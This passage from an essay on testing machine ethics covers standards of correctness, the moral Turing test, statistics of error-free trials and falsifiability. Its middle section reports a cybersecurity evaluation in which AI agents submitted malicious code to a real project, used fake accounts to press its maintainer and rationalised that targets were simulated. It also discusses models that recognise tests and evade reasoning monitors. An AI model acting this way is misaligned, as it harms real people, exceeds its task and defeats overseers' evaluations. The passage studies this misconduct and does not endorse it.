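But Tolmeijer and colleagues saw the three clusters only "at first glance" and did not measure who cites whom. Counting citations could test their impression. If the clusters were equally large and researchers cited papers without regard to cluster, about a third of citations would be to papers in the author's own cluster. A figure of 90% would support the impression, although researchers also cite close colleagues simply because they use the same methods.

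The ratings are open to doubt too. Tolmeijer and colleagues infer high strategic dependence from disagreement, but people who disagree can ignore one another. A LIDA researcher, for example, may never need to convince a logician. Functional dependence also looks lower than "medium" among researchers who use cognitive architectures. Gläser and colleagues argue that researchers who use different methods depend little on one another's methods. Each of the nine studies in the review by Hajdas used a different architecture, so an improvement to one would have been of little direct use to the other eight groups.

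Gläser and colleagues object more generally that Whitley's dimensions are hard to measure. Researchers can describe how uncertain their own project is, but they have no scale for comparing their field with another. Uncertainty can also vary widely within one field, as earlier studies found in a branch of atomic physics. Whitley's account is therefore a plausible description of machine ethics but weak evidence about causes. The influence could also run the other way, since a few widely used tests would make researchers less uncertain about methods and goals.

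### Publishing, money and language models

Researchers may get more credit for a new architecture than for retesting an old one, though the evidence for this is indirect. Hajdas found that none of the nine studies set out mainly to assess how well an architecture supports moral reasoning. It was unclear whether the researchers chose their architectures for particular strengths or out of familiarity. Five of the studies proposed adding mechanisms or connecting existing ones in future work, while two called for more extensive testing.

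Journals may preserve the habit of proposing designs without testing them. Engwall (2018), in *Structural Conditions for Interdisciplinarity*, explains that prospective authors read a journal's earlier papers to judge what it will accept, and that reviewers tend to reject work that departs too far from the usual pattern. Engwall was describing research in general, but if the same happens in machine ethics, newcomers could learn that a new design and a worked example are enough to get published.

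A thorough test of the care robot would also need a roboticist, a philosopher and several nurses. Engwall argues that cooperation across disciplines suffers when universities hire and judge people within a single discipline. But Engwall expects loosely organised fields to be more open to such cooperation, so this obstacle should be smaller in machine ethics than in a field with strict shared methods.

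Author lists suggest the teams are small. Madl and Franklin wrote the CareBot chapter, Lerma and Peñaloza proposed NAEL, and Wen worked alone. A small team has less time to build a baseline or recruit participants, but it can still run a useful test, as Jones and Wray did with a team of two.

The role of money is the hardest to establish. Funders do support machine ethics. For example, the Swiss defence department's research arm and the Swiss National Science Foundation funded the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues. But a survey costs much less than a long series of trials with robots and patients, and two grants are little evidence of what funders prefer.

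Language models have probably drawn people and money away from older architectures. According to *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethics of language models. An earlier survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, with no limit on dates, covered 49 papers on moral machines of every kind. These numbers show how fast work on language models grew, but they don't measure how many researchers changed direction, because the two surveys used different criteria. Designers of whole systems, including Wen and Goertzel, have also turned to language models.

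This shift can't be the original cause, because tests were scarce before it. Easier access to a working system hasn't always led to better tests either. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) proposes ten criteria for artificial moral agents in the era of language models. Its supplement records ChatGPT's responses to six scenarios, all presented on a single day in July 2025. The researchers had first given the model the section of the paper that explains the criteria, so it had a description of the qualities to display. The supplement works as the illustration it was meant to be. But missing components and hand-coded inputs can't explain why the paper offers no stricter test, because the system already existed, accepted plain English and was cheap to run.

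Weak testing is also common in other work on language models. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate AI moral reasoning, reports that studies of models' justifications typically rely on subjective ratings or surface checks such as consistency, rather than testing whether the stated reasoning supports the decision.

### What conceptual work is good for

A paper without an experiment can still be valuable. Scheutz used reasoning alone to explain why a list of forbidden actions could leave a robot with no permitted action. Wallach and colleagues listed the parts that a moral LIDA agent still needed, so later researchers knew what to build. Tolmeijer and colleagues accept that informal evaluation, such as a worked example, may be justified when researchers are mainly building a theory. Testing too early can also mislead. If LIDA's designers had scored its moral choices in 2010,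 a poor result might have shown only that the agent was unfinished.

A demonstration is a reasonable first step because its failures can be informative, as when the patrol robot stayed where it was. Researchers also need time to test their proposals. Hajdas found that researchers who build moral agents on cognitive architectures generally see the current limits as natural in a young field. NAEL and Wen's framework both date from 2025, so it would be unfair to criticize them yet for lacking results.

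This defence is weaker for papers that make larger claims. A worked example is enough for a paper that claims only that an agent can represent a duty. But Wen promises "Inherently Safer AGI" in a title, and Goertzel offers a practical path to beneficial AGI in a 2025 paper. Those are claims about how agents will behave, and designers can't support them with a diagram or a story about a drought.

The defence also depends on somebody doing the work needed before the tests can be run. Five years after LIDA's designers described a moral agent, LIDA still could not deliberate, and no later version seems to have appeared. It now looks more like an abandoned project than a slow one. Goertzel's project is active, but it has produced two decades of plans without a scored test of moral choices, so another revision gives readers little new reason to believe that the design will work. This does not show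 that either design is wrong, and a good test could still vindicate either of them.

### Have AI coding agents made testing cheaper?

Testing these proposals in simulation has almost certainly become easier. Avasthi (2026) writes that people who use AI tools, or leave agents to run analyses overnight, can get from a question to a result in days instead of months. That is an opinion about science in general, but it applies to much of the work missing here. A coding agent could write the ordinary route planner that Jones and Wray lacked as a baseline, simulate the drought in the Arid Valley, or run the contest between LIDA's timer and the objection about stealing.

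Some of the testing still needs people. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), a paper on AI agents in social science, sorts research tasks by how far people can reduce them to explicit procedures and how much they depend on knowledge that nobody can fully put into words. Running a content swap 1,000 times is almost entirely procedural, but judging which refusals a good nurse would accept relies on experience, so researchers still need nurses. Augello, Città and colleagues had 64 people talk with their storytelling agent, and faster programming would not have shortened those conversations.

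Language models can also translate a written case into the logical statements or numbers that an older program needs. This replaces much of the manual preparation, but the model then selects which facts to include, which is part of the moral judgment. A fair test would therefore give the same translated cases to both the architecture and its baseline.

Coding agents help less with components that the designers never specified. An agent building LIDA's metacognition today would have to invent most of it. If the finished system failed a test, the fault might lie in the agent's additions rather than in LIDA. So in 2026, high cost is a poor excuse for not running a simulation, but still a fair one for not running a trial with patients or for leaving a design unfinished.

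The same tools make untested proposals easier to write. In October 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, tightened its limits on submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained that AI tools had put in doubt the old practical limit on how fast people could produce papers. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363. These figures cover every subject and do not separate tested ideas from untested ones.

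In machine ethics, for example, Goertzel finished his AI-assisted paper on honesty before his agent was running the audits continuously. A proposal needs only text, while a good test may also need participants, experts and equipment, so AI tools probably save more work on proposals than on tests. If reviewers and readers keep accepting designs with a worked example, the share of untested proposals is likely to rise. The new limit of two submissions a month won't prevent that, because it applies equally to papers with and without experiments.

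## What can a test of moral behaviour show?

Suppose a group has finished its care robot and prepared 200 test cases in which someone refuses medication. Before the group can count successes, it needs a standard of correctness, meaning a way to decide which responses are right. The usual candidates are public opinion, expert judgement, the law and a formal specification, but a robot could do well by any of them and still behave badly.

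### Four standards of correctness

Public opinion is the easiest standard to measure. Researchers show the cases to several hundred people and count how often the robot picks the response that most of them prefer. The majority may be wrong, however, and the score is hard to interpret when people are divided. If 70% would remind the man again and 30% would leave him alone, a robot that reminds him gets full marks, although nearly a third of the people think it did the wrong thing.

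Experts know things that the public doesn't, such as what happens when a heart patient misses a dose, and they can explain their answers. Kilov and colleagues used ethicists as a baseline for language models and scored five skills: noticing morally relevant features, weighting them, turning them into reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising when information is missing. Separate scores are more informative than a single verdict, because a robot may notice that the man is confused and still give his confusion too little weight. But experts disagree, so whoever picks the panel can influence the result; cardiologists and patients' advocates might well mark the same response differently.

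The law has the advantage that it is public and that courts have applied it to real disputes. But it does not settle most questions of everyday conduct, and a robot that obeys an unjust law may do serious wrong. Laws also differ between countries, so the same robot could pass the test in one and fail it in another.

A formal specification removes the ambiguity. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, represent everyone affected by a decision as points in a network, with links between those who influence one another. A welfare function U scores the state of the whole network. The true value of a course of action is then

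M* = Σ γ^t U(s(t)),

where s(t) is the state of the network at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later effects count for less. No real agent can calculate this in full, so it has to treat some people as a group or look only a few steps ahead. Kanwal and colleagues define "moral regret" as the expected loss from using such a shortcut instead of the full calculation. A care robot that considers only tonight's tablet would have high regret if its nagging led the man to refuse his tablets for the rest of the week.

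But this measure takes the welfare function as given, and Kanwal and colleagues say they don't argue for any particular values. If U gives no weight to the man's right to decide, a robot with zero regret may press him every evening.

Kanwal and colleagues also point out that people with the same values can disagree because some consider more people or look further ahead. Testers could check for this by giving all raters the same information about who is affected and what happens next, then asking them again, since any disagreement that disappears was probably not about values.

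According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, recent tests of language models reach different conclusions about what the models can do because each test defines moral competence differently.

### Starting with undisputed cases

A useful test is still possible because people agree about many ordinary cases. Testers could show the 200 refusals to 20 nurses, ask each nurse to answer alone, and select the cases on which at least 19 agree. They would score the robot on those first and report the disputed cases separately.

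In a disputed case, the best response may be to ask somebody. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer and colleagues cite researchers who think a machine should not act on its own where people have reached no consensus, but they reply that a decision not to act also has a moral side. If the care robot does nothing whenever nurses would disagree, the man misses his dose, so testers have to score inaction as well.

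Passing easy cases is only weak evidence that a robot can handle hard ones, since a short script could pass many of the easy ones. Failing an easy case is much stronger evidence that something is wrong with the robot, because evaluators can recognise the mistake without first settling a philosophical dispute.

### The moral Turing test

In 2000 the philosophers Colin Allen and Gary Varner, with Jason Zinser, proposed a test that would avoid having to choose an ethical theory. They adapted Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the moral Turing test, the conversation is about morality, and the machine passes if questioners can't identify it more often than chance.

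Because this version favours machines that talk well, Allen, Varner and Zinser also described a comparative test, in which judges read accounts of what a person and a machine each did, with identifying details removed. The judges say which of the two acted less morally, and the machine passes if they don't choose it significantly more often than the person. They aren't asked to spot the machine, because an unusually kind machine might then fail for behaving too well.

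Allen, Varner and Zinser recognised that this standard might be too low. Suppose judges compare the care robot with nurses in 100 pairs of cases. They rate the nurse lower in 90 pairs because the nurse was short-tempered, and the robot lower in the other 10 because it left a patient lying on the floor, so the robot passes easily.

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz rejected the whole approach in *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016). They argued that imitation is the wrong basis for judging a machine, for three reasons:

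- A system can pass by deceiving the judge.
- It can give acceptable answers that rest on inadequate reasoning.
- It can match people while falling short of what its own abilities allow. A robot that remembers every earlier refusal and measures the man's pulse continuously ought to do better than a tired nurse.

Arnold and Scheutz preferred verification, in which designers build transparent, accountable reasoning processes that reliably indicate in advance how a system will perform. This is a better standard where engineers can meet it, as Dennis and colleagues did for one rule in a small robot. It is much harder to meet for a language model. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), researchers can trace some causal links inside smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on the morally important considerations.

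### Competence and imitation

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, a group led by Google DeepMind researchers, address the problem of imitation in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (*Nature*, February 2026). They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Two models can give the same good answer even if only one of them is competent.

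Besides this facsimile problem, they identify two other obstacles. Moral decisions depend on many interacting considerations, some of which aren't moral, and people with different moral views use the same model around the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* explains that a model can also answer from several incompatible moral perspectives rather than from a stable one of its own.

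Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial and confirmatory tests. For the care robot, a tester might start with a case it handles well, in which it gently explains to the man why his heart tablet matters. The tester then changes one fact, so that a nurse has already given him tonight's tablet and a second one could harm him. A robot that responds to the relevant considerations will stop trying to persuade him, while one that has learned how conversations about refused tablets usually go may carry on. The tester can also change something irrelevant, such as the man's name or the colour of the tablet, which should not affect what the robot does.

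Nobody can test an agent in every situation. An agent that responds to the right considerations has a better chance of handling a new case than one that has memorised the old ones. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's authors works, quotes the group's view that competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* applies the idea to a model's arguments. Argumentation theorists have listed critical questions for common types of argument. For example, if the care robot argues that the man should take the tablet because a cardiologist prescribed it, a tester can ask whether the cardiologist knew about his new dizzy spells. An imitation is expected to fail when someone challenges the individual steps, but a fluent model may have learned to answer such challenges too. An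 argument that survives them is defensible, but it may not be what led the model to its choice.

Libert and colleagues look for structural signs of competence instead of using human judges. They test whether a choice stays the same when the wording changes. This requires no agreement about which choice is right, but a consistently cruel agent would also pass.

### Judging an action and carrying it out

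A system's answers to questions are evidence about its actions only if it acts on its own judgements. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) considers it much harder to test whether a model will misbehave when given the opportunity than to test what it can do.

AISI's own experience in July 2026 shows why. It was testing how well several AI models could solve a cybersecurity challenge, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs recorded in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 such runs out of 43 for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic developed. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer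 to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Axios reported in August that AISI at first didn't know when the agent had understood that its actions were real (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). In AISI's follow-up experiments on this question, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model carry on in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

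After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not described an attack as harmful and out of scope. After all 16, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The model would therefore have scored well on a questionnaire that tested its judgement of an attack it went on to carry out.

Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, including Mythos 5.

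In 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack, depending on the model, the model's written reasoning explicitly mentioned harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 also often concluded on poor grounds that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

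Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They say this was probably "motivated reasoning" to finish the task, but they lacked the information about the model's training needed to confirm it.

Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a news account of its assessment. It also noted, as mitigation, that Mythos 5 had first tried methods within the rules and that a mistake in the instructions had made success by those methods very difficult or impossible.

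Anthropic replayed the run many times without real internet access. In replays that started from early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. That fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when the edited transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" may be responsible.

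This may explain why Anthropic's early edits had a large effect and AISI's edits had almost none until they became an outright prohibition. AISI made its edits when the model was about to submit the code, and by then the model had a plan. The comparison isn't exact, because AISI edited a summary and Anthropic edited the model's reasoning. In both investigations, an AI model also simulated the results of the agent's actions.

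A good test of the care robot would therefore start in the middle of a task. Besides asking the robot whether it may hide a tablet in a man's yoghurt, testers should see what it does after four reminders have failed, when the yoghurt is on the table and it has been told that every patient must take his medicine.

A LIDA agent could show the same gap if it stated the rule against stealing when asked but still copied the software. A designer who claims that an architecture connects judgement to action can test the claim by giving the agent the same case both as a question and as a task.

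### When an agent recognises the test

A test is less informative if the agent behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, separates two properties. Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to recognise a test, whether or not it mentions this in its output. Evaluation invariance is the extent to which its behaviour stays the same whether or not it recognises a test. High awareness would not be a problem for testers if invariance were also high.

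OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, show how a model's awareness of being tested complicates comparisons with other models. It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But according to the system card, OpenAI's published safety report on the model, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

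Equal scores can then hide unequal behaviour. Suppose an agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which happens in a share a of the cases, and fails at a rate f in the rest. The testers will observe a failure rate of

(1 − a) × f.

An older agent that recognises 20% of the tests and otherwise fails 5% of the time gets an observed rate of 4%. So does a newer agent that recognises 60% and otherwise fails 10% of the time. The newer agent is twice as likely to fail when it doesn't notice a test, and the scores give no hint of it. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's results don't show that this happened.)

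Järviniemi and colleagues met the same difficulty in a larger experiment that put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios similar to the July incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. Of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models had better values or were better at spotting the test.

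Awareness of being tested can also make an agent look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, and in 89% of runs its reasoning included the claim that the results of its actions were fabricated. It may have attacked partly because nobody seemed to be at risk. The attacks still broke its instructions, and such claims can be wrong, as when Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated. AISI's researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's output describes its surroundings as simulated.

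Developers can partly measure a model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 and found that in 43% of its audit transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether the change was for the better. Developers could find out by running a more realistic and a less realistic version of the same scenario and comparing the results.

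These concerns do not apply to a robot that follows four camera rules, because it cannot recognise a test. But they may apply to agents with a language model built in, such as the one Wen proposes and the one Goertzel's team has built.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the care robot handles 20 refusals without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^20. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, a tester sets this chance to 5%:

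(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

A robot that fails 14% of the time would get through 20 cases without a mistake about once in 20 attempts. A perfect score on 20 cases therefore makes higher failure rates implausible but doesn't rule out 14%. For larger tests with no mistakes, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a close approximation of this upper limit.

| Cases without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
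|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Pontier and Hoorn's medical reasoner agreed with the experts in all six of its cases, and MoralDM matched people's choices in all eight of its first dilemmas. With so few cases, the true error rates could have been above 30%, even if the cases had been a random sample of the problems such systems would face.

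Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often the situation arises. In a care home with 50 residents who each take medicine three times a day, the robot would offer 54,750 doses a year. If residents refuse 2% of them, the robot would face 1,095 refusals and mishandle about 11 of them at that rate. That may be tolerable if a failure is an extra reminder, but not if it is a hidden overdose.

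The calculation assumes independent cases, and testers can easily break this assumption without noticing. For example, they might reach 300 runs by running each of 20 scenarios 15 times. If the robot always responds to a given scenario in the same way, the repetitions add no information, and the limit is still 14%. The limit also rises when an agent recognises scenarios as tests. If it behaves well in 240 of 300 scenarios for that reason, only the other 60 are informative about its ordinary conduct, and the limit rises from 1% to about 5%.

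Why a model behaved well in a test also matters. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's 100 scenarios, but its reasoning for holding back was mostly about practical obstacles, not harm or the limits of its task. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such a model might attack more often where attacking is easier.

Above all, the test cases have to be representative, meaning that they resemble a random sample of the situations in which people will use the robot. Suppose all 300 cases involve patients who refuse openly, but 5% of the patients in the home hide the tablet under their tongue. The test provides no information about those patients, so the robot could fail with every one of them, and its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. Running another 3,000 cases of open refusal would reduce only the first term of that sum.

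Testers can seek out unusual situations, as in the adversarial tests that Haas and colleagues recommend. This is a good way to discover failures, but the share of these cases that a robot fails does not estimate how often it will fail in use, because the testers chose them for their difficulty. The limit also applies only to the version of the robot that was tested, not to one that has since learned from its patients.

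## What would make a claim of built-in ethics falsifiable?

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper used this idea to separate science from other kinds of thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he argued that no number of observations can prove a universal law, while a single genuine exception contradicts it. He therefore read scientific laws as prohibitions, as when the law of conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines. He also held that evidence supports a theory only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that could have failed, because supporting examples are easy to find for almost any theory.

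A single case of a care robot hiding a tablet in a patient's food would refute the claim that it never does so. But the claim that the robot is ethical because of its architecture does not rule out any particular behaviour, so its designers have to specify much more before any observation can count against it.

### Where the blame can go

Suppose the designers predict that the robot will respect every competent refusal, and a nurse then finds the heart tablet in the man's yoghurt. The designers can still defend the architecture by saying that somebody set the weight on a missed dose too high, that a loud television drowned out the refusal, or that they haven't yet built the module for reviewing plans. Any of these explanations may be true.

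Physicists have the same difficulty. Newton's laws alone don't predict what an astronomer will see tonight, because the prediction also requires the positions, masses and speeds of the planets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes the account of science that the philosopher built around this fact. Lakatos thought scientists work in research programmes, each with a hard core of central claims and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they can change. When a planet strays from its predicted path, Newtonians keep the laws and look for another body whose gravity is pulling on it, which Lakatos considered rational.

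For a whole-system proposal, the hard core might be that a certain architecture makes agents behave better. The belt would include the weights, the sensors and each module's settings. In LIDA, the timer's length is part of the belt, and the competition for attention is close to the core.

Popper also accepted that one apparent counterexample is never enough in practice, since the observer may have made a mistake. He thought repeated tests usually reveal what went wrong. In the yoghurt case, testers could give the robot an accurate transcript of the refusal and run the scene again, then correct the weight and run it once more. If the tablet still ends up in the yoghurt, neither the television nor the weight can explain the failure.

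When designers blame an agent's failures on a module that hasn't been built, nobody can test that excuse yet. They should therefore describe what the module will do and which failures will stop once it exists, so that others can check the prediction later.

### Judging an architecture by its development

Allen Newell, a co-creator of Soar, argued in 1990 that researchers should judge cognitive architectures as Lakatos judged research programmes. Cooper (2007) defended this approach in *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures*. Cooper accepted that nobody can directly falsify an architecture, but argued that it can still develop scientifically if its developers broadly follow Lakatos's principles. Cooper found that Soar's developers had followed them only loosely.

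This is a fair reply to anyone who would reject a design after one bad result, but Lakatos did not think persistence was enough. He called a programme progressive if each new version predicts something that neither its predecessor nor its rivals did, and if some of those predictions come true. His example was Halley, who used Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would reappear, and it did so 72 years later. A programme degenerates if its new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. *Falsification and consciousness* stresses that Lakatos did not abandon falsification, because failed predictions still help to distinguish a progressive programme from a degenerating one.

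Suppose the robot's designers add a module that reviews its plans, and the robot stops hiding tablets. That alone is a repair. It would be progress if the designers had also correctly predicted that the new version would stop reading patients' letters to find out why they refuse tablets, a problem nobody had tuned it to avoid. Lakatos thought a struggling programme could recover, so a long run of repairs suggests that a programme is in trouble but doesn't prove that it has failed.

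Schultheis's *Computational and Explanatory Power of Cognitive Architectures* extended Cooper's analysis of ACT-R, the architecture on which Augello and Città's group later built their storytelling agent. ACT-R's core includes the distinction between knowing facts and knowing how to do things, which has not changed since 1976. Its belt has changed a great deal and has about 50 adjustable parameters. Schultheis reviewed the 35 papers on the ACT-R website that presented models published in 2007 or 2008, and found that 17 changed the belt considerably. Researchers also rarely rebuilt old models in new versions of ACT-R, so nobody could tell whether a new version explained more than the last or just different things.

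A new version of an agent could lose a moral behaviour that an earlier version had. If version 2 refuses to lie and version 3 respects people's refusals, readers may assume that version 3 does both. Rerunning every moral test after each change, as Madl and Franklin propose, would show whether it does.

Schultheis also asked what ACT-R cannot do. If people respond more slowly in condition A than in condition B, but modellers could just as easily use an architecture to produce the opposite result, a good fit to the data is weak evidence for the architecture. To test the extent of this problem, Schultheis programmed a universal Turing machine in ACT-R, a simple abstract computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. The machine had four states and six symbols, and each of the 24 combinations needed its own four rules. Because ACT-R can run this machine, it can compute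 anything that any computer can.

If the same architecture can run a robot that respects refusals or one that ignores them, a well-behaved robot is no evidence that the architecture is ethical. A designer who claims built-in ethics must specify which bad behaviour the architecture prevents, or at least makes harder to produce. An experimenter could test the weaker claim by, for example, comparing how many lessons an agent needs to learn to respect refusals with how many it needs to learn to ignore them.

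### Programs named after what they should do

A reader can easily miss this flexibility if the parts of a program have impressive names. The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized such names, which he called "wishful mnemonics", in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). In his main example, which Melanie Mitchell quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott proposed calling the loop "G0034" instead, and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

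Giving components human-like names is still common. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025), a review of architectures that monitor their own processing, found operators with names such as "Infer" and "Pose Question". It notes that such labels can have precise technical definitions, and it reports the argument that people find a system easier to predict and control when its model of itself uses familiar psychological terms. A human-like name therefore doesn't prove a mistake, but it needs a definition.

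Machine ethics has many such names, and a reader can check them by replacing each moral label with a neutral symbol and asking what the system still does. Three cases from earlier designs turn out differently:

- The Busan group's robot refused to walk after seeing an X, which stood for danger or immorality. With neutral symbols, its rule becomes "after shape S1, disable action A1". Nothing about danger or morality remains.
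- Albarracin and colleagues gave their game-playing agents an "empathy parameter". If it becomes K7, the formula still gives the partner's payoff a weight of K7 in the agent's choice. A real form of concern for the partner survives, although much of what people mean by empathy, such as noticing distress, was never there.
- Laukkonen and colleagues proposed "emptiness", which reduces an agent's commitment to its prior beliefs. With the label gone, what remains is an exponent that weakens good and bad goals alike.

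Changing the names in an ordinary program doesn't change its behaviour, so the check tests only the description. Language models are different, because words are their input. Preferences in Wen's proposed agents, for instance, are sentences, so a tester could replace "safe" with "G0034" throughout and define G0034 in terms of pulse, injuries and missed doses. If the agent then behaved much worse, its good behaviour probably depended on what the language model had learned about the word "safe", and less of it could be credited to Wen's hierarchy of agents.

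Descriptions of results need to be neutral too. Mitchell points out that researchers also name benchmarks after the skills they hope to test. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises studies that describe AI behaviour in terms of human beliefs and desires. In one of its examples, a model was told to write positive comments about a company's electric vehicle research and did not mention this request in its answer. The experimenters concluded that deception could happen spontaneously. A neutral report would state only that the answer omitted the request and leave the reason for further tests. Similarly, "the robot broke an agreed norm in 4% of refusals" is a better result to publish than "the robot scored 96% for moral competence".

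### What to state in advance

A designer can make a claim of built-in ethics testable by publishing six things before the trial. For the care robot, they might look like this:

1. The domain: competent adults in care homes who refuse a prescribed medicine.
2. The predicted behaviour: the robot breaks one of the norms that nurses have agreed on in no more than 5% of refusals, and still delivers at least 95% of the doses that patients accept.
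3. The baseline: an ordinary planning program with the same sensors, patient records, language model and moral rules.
4. The component responsible: a module that reviews each plan before the robot acts.
5. The result that would count against the claim: the robot's rate of broken norms is less than 3 percentage points below the baseline's, or removing the module makes no clear difference.
6. The testers: people outside the design team, who write the cases and keep them from the programmers.

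The prediction includes the accepted doses because a robot can avoid breaking norms by doing nothing, as Jones and Wray's patrol robot did. The baseline needs the same information as the new robot because extra information could explain any advantage the new robot shows. If only the new robot can read the nurse's note that the man is confused, the trial mostly measures the value of the note.

The last item matters because designers tend to improve a system until it passes their own tests. *Ethical Test Driven Development*, by Highstead, West and colleagues, turns this practice into a design method, much as Madl and Franklin proposed for CareBot, and connects it with Popper's idea of falsification. In this version, philosophers write the moral tests and the programmers see only those tests. The group demonstrated the method with an ACT-R agent that controls a switch in front of a runaway tram.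 With no code, the agent let the tram kill a person. The programmers then made it always throw the switch, but it failed when a test included somebody on the other track. Next they made it check both tracks, and finally they made it compare the number of people on each.

The programmers changed the agent after each failure until it passed every test. This is a sensible way to build an agent and track its failures, but testing a claim about the architecture requires cases the programmers have not yet used. Highstead and colleagues recognised that the agent would fail one such case, the version of the trolley problem with a man on a bridge, because an agent that simply minimises deaths would push him onto the tracks.

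Researchers who study consciousness have gone further and let supporters of rival theories agree on the test. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* (Negro, 2024) discusses one such project, the Cogitate Consortium, which tested a neural version of global workspace theory, the theory behind LIDA, against integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a measure of how strongly a system's parts affect one another. Global workspace theory predicted that researchers would need signals from the front of the brain to decode what a person consciously sees, while integrated information theory predicted that signals from the back would be enough. The results on decoding and on how long the brain activity lasts favoured integrated information theory, but the result on connections between brain areas was closer to the global workspace prediction.

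Stanislas Dehaene, a leading defender of the workspace theory, replied that a proper evaluation should wait for the consortium's next experiment. Negro considers this rational for the reasons Lakatos gave. Even so, the results limited how either side could adjust its theory. The procedure would suit machine ethics, though the results themselves have no bearing on whether a LIDA agent would behave well. A LIDA researcher and a researcher who expects a plain planner to do just as well could agree on the cases and the scoring before either program runs.

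Researchers testing the claim would need to choose cases on which the competing hypotheses make different predictions. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if the observed result is very likely when the hypothesis is true and very unlikely when it is false. In 1919, for instance, two expeditions measured how far the sun bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicted 1.75 arc seconds and Newton's 0.87, and the results were 1.98 and 1.61. If both the LIDA agent and the planner are almost certain to leave a calm, well-informed patient alone, that case tests neither hypothesis. A case in which the patient changes his mind halfway through a reminder might distinguish between them.

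### Finding out which part did the work

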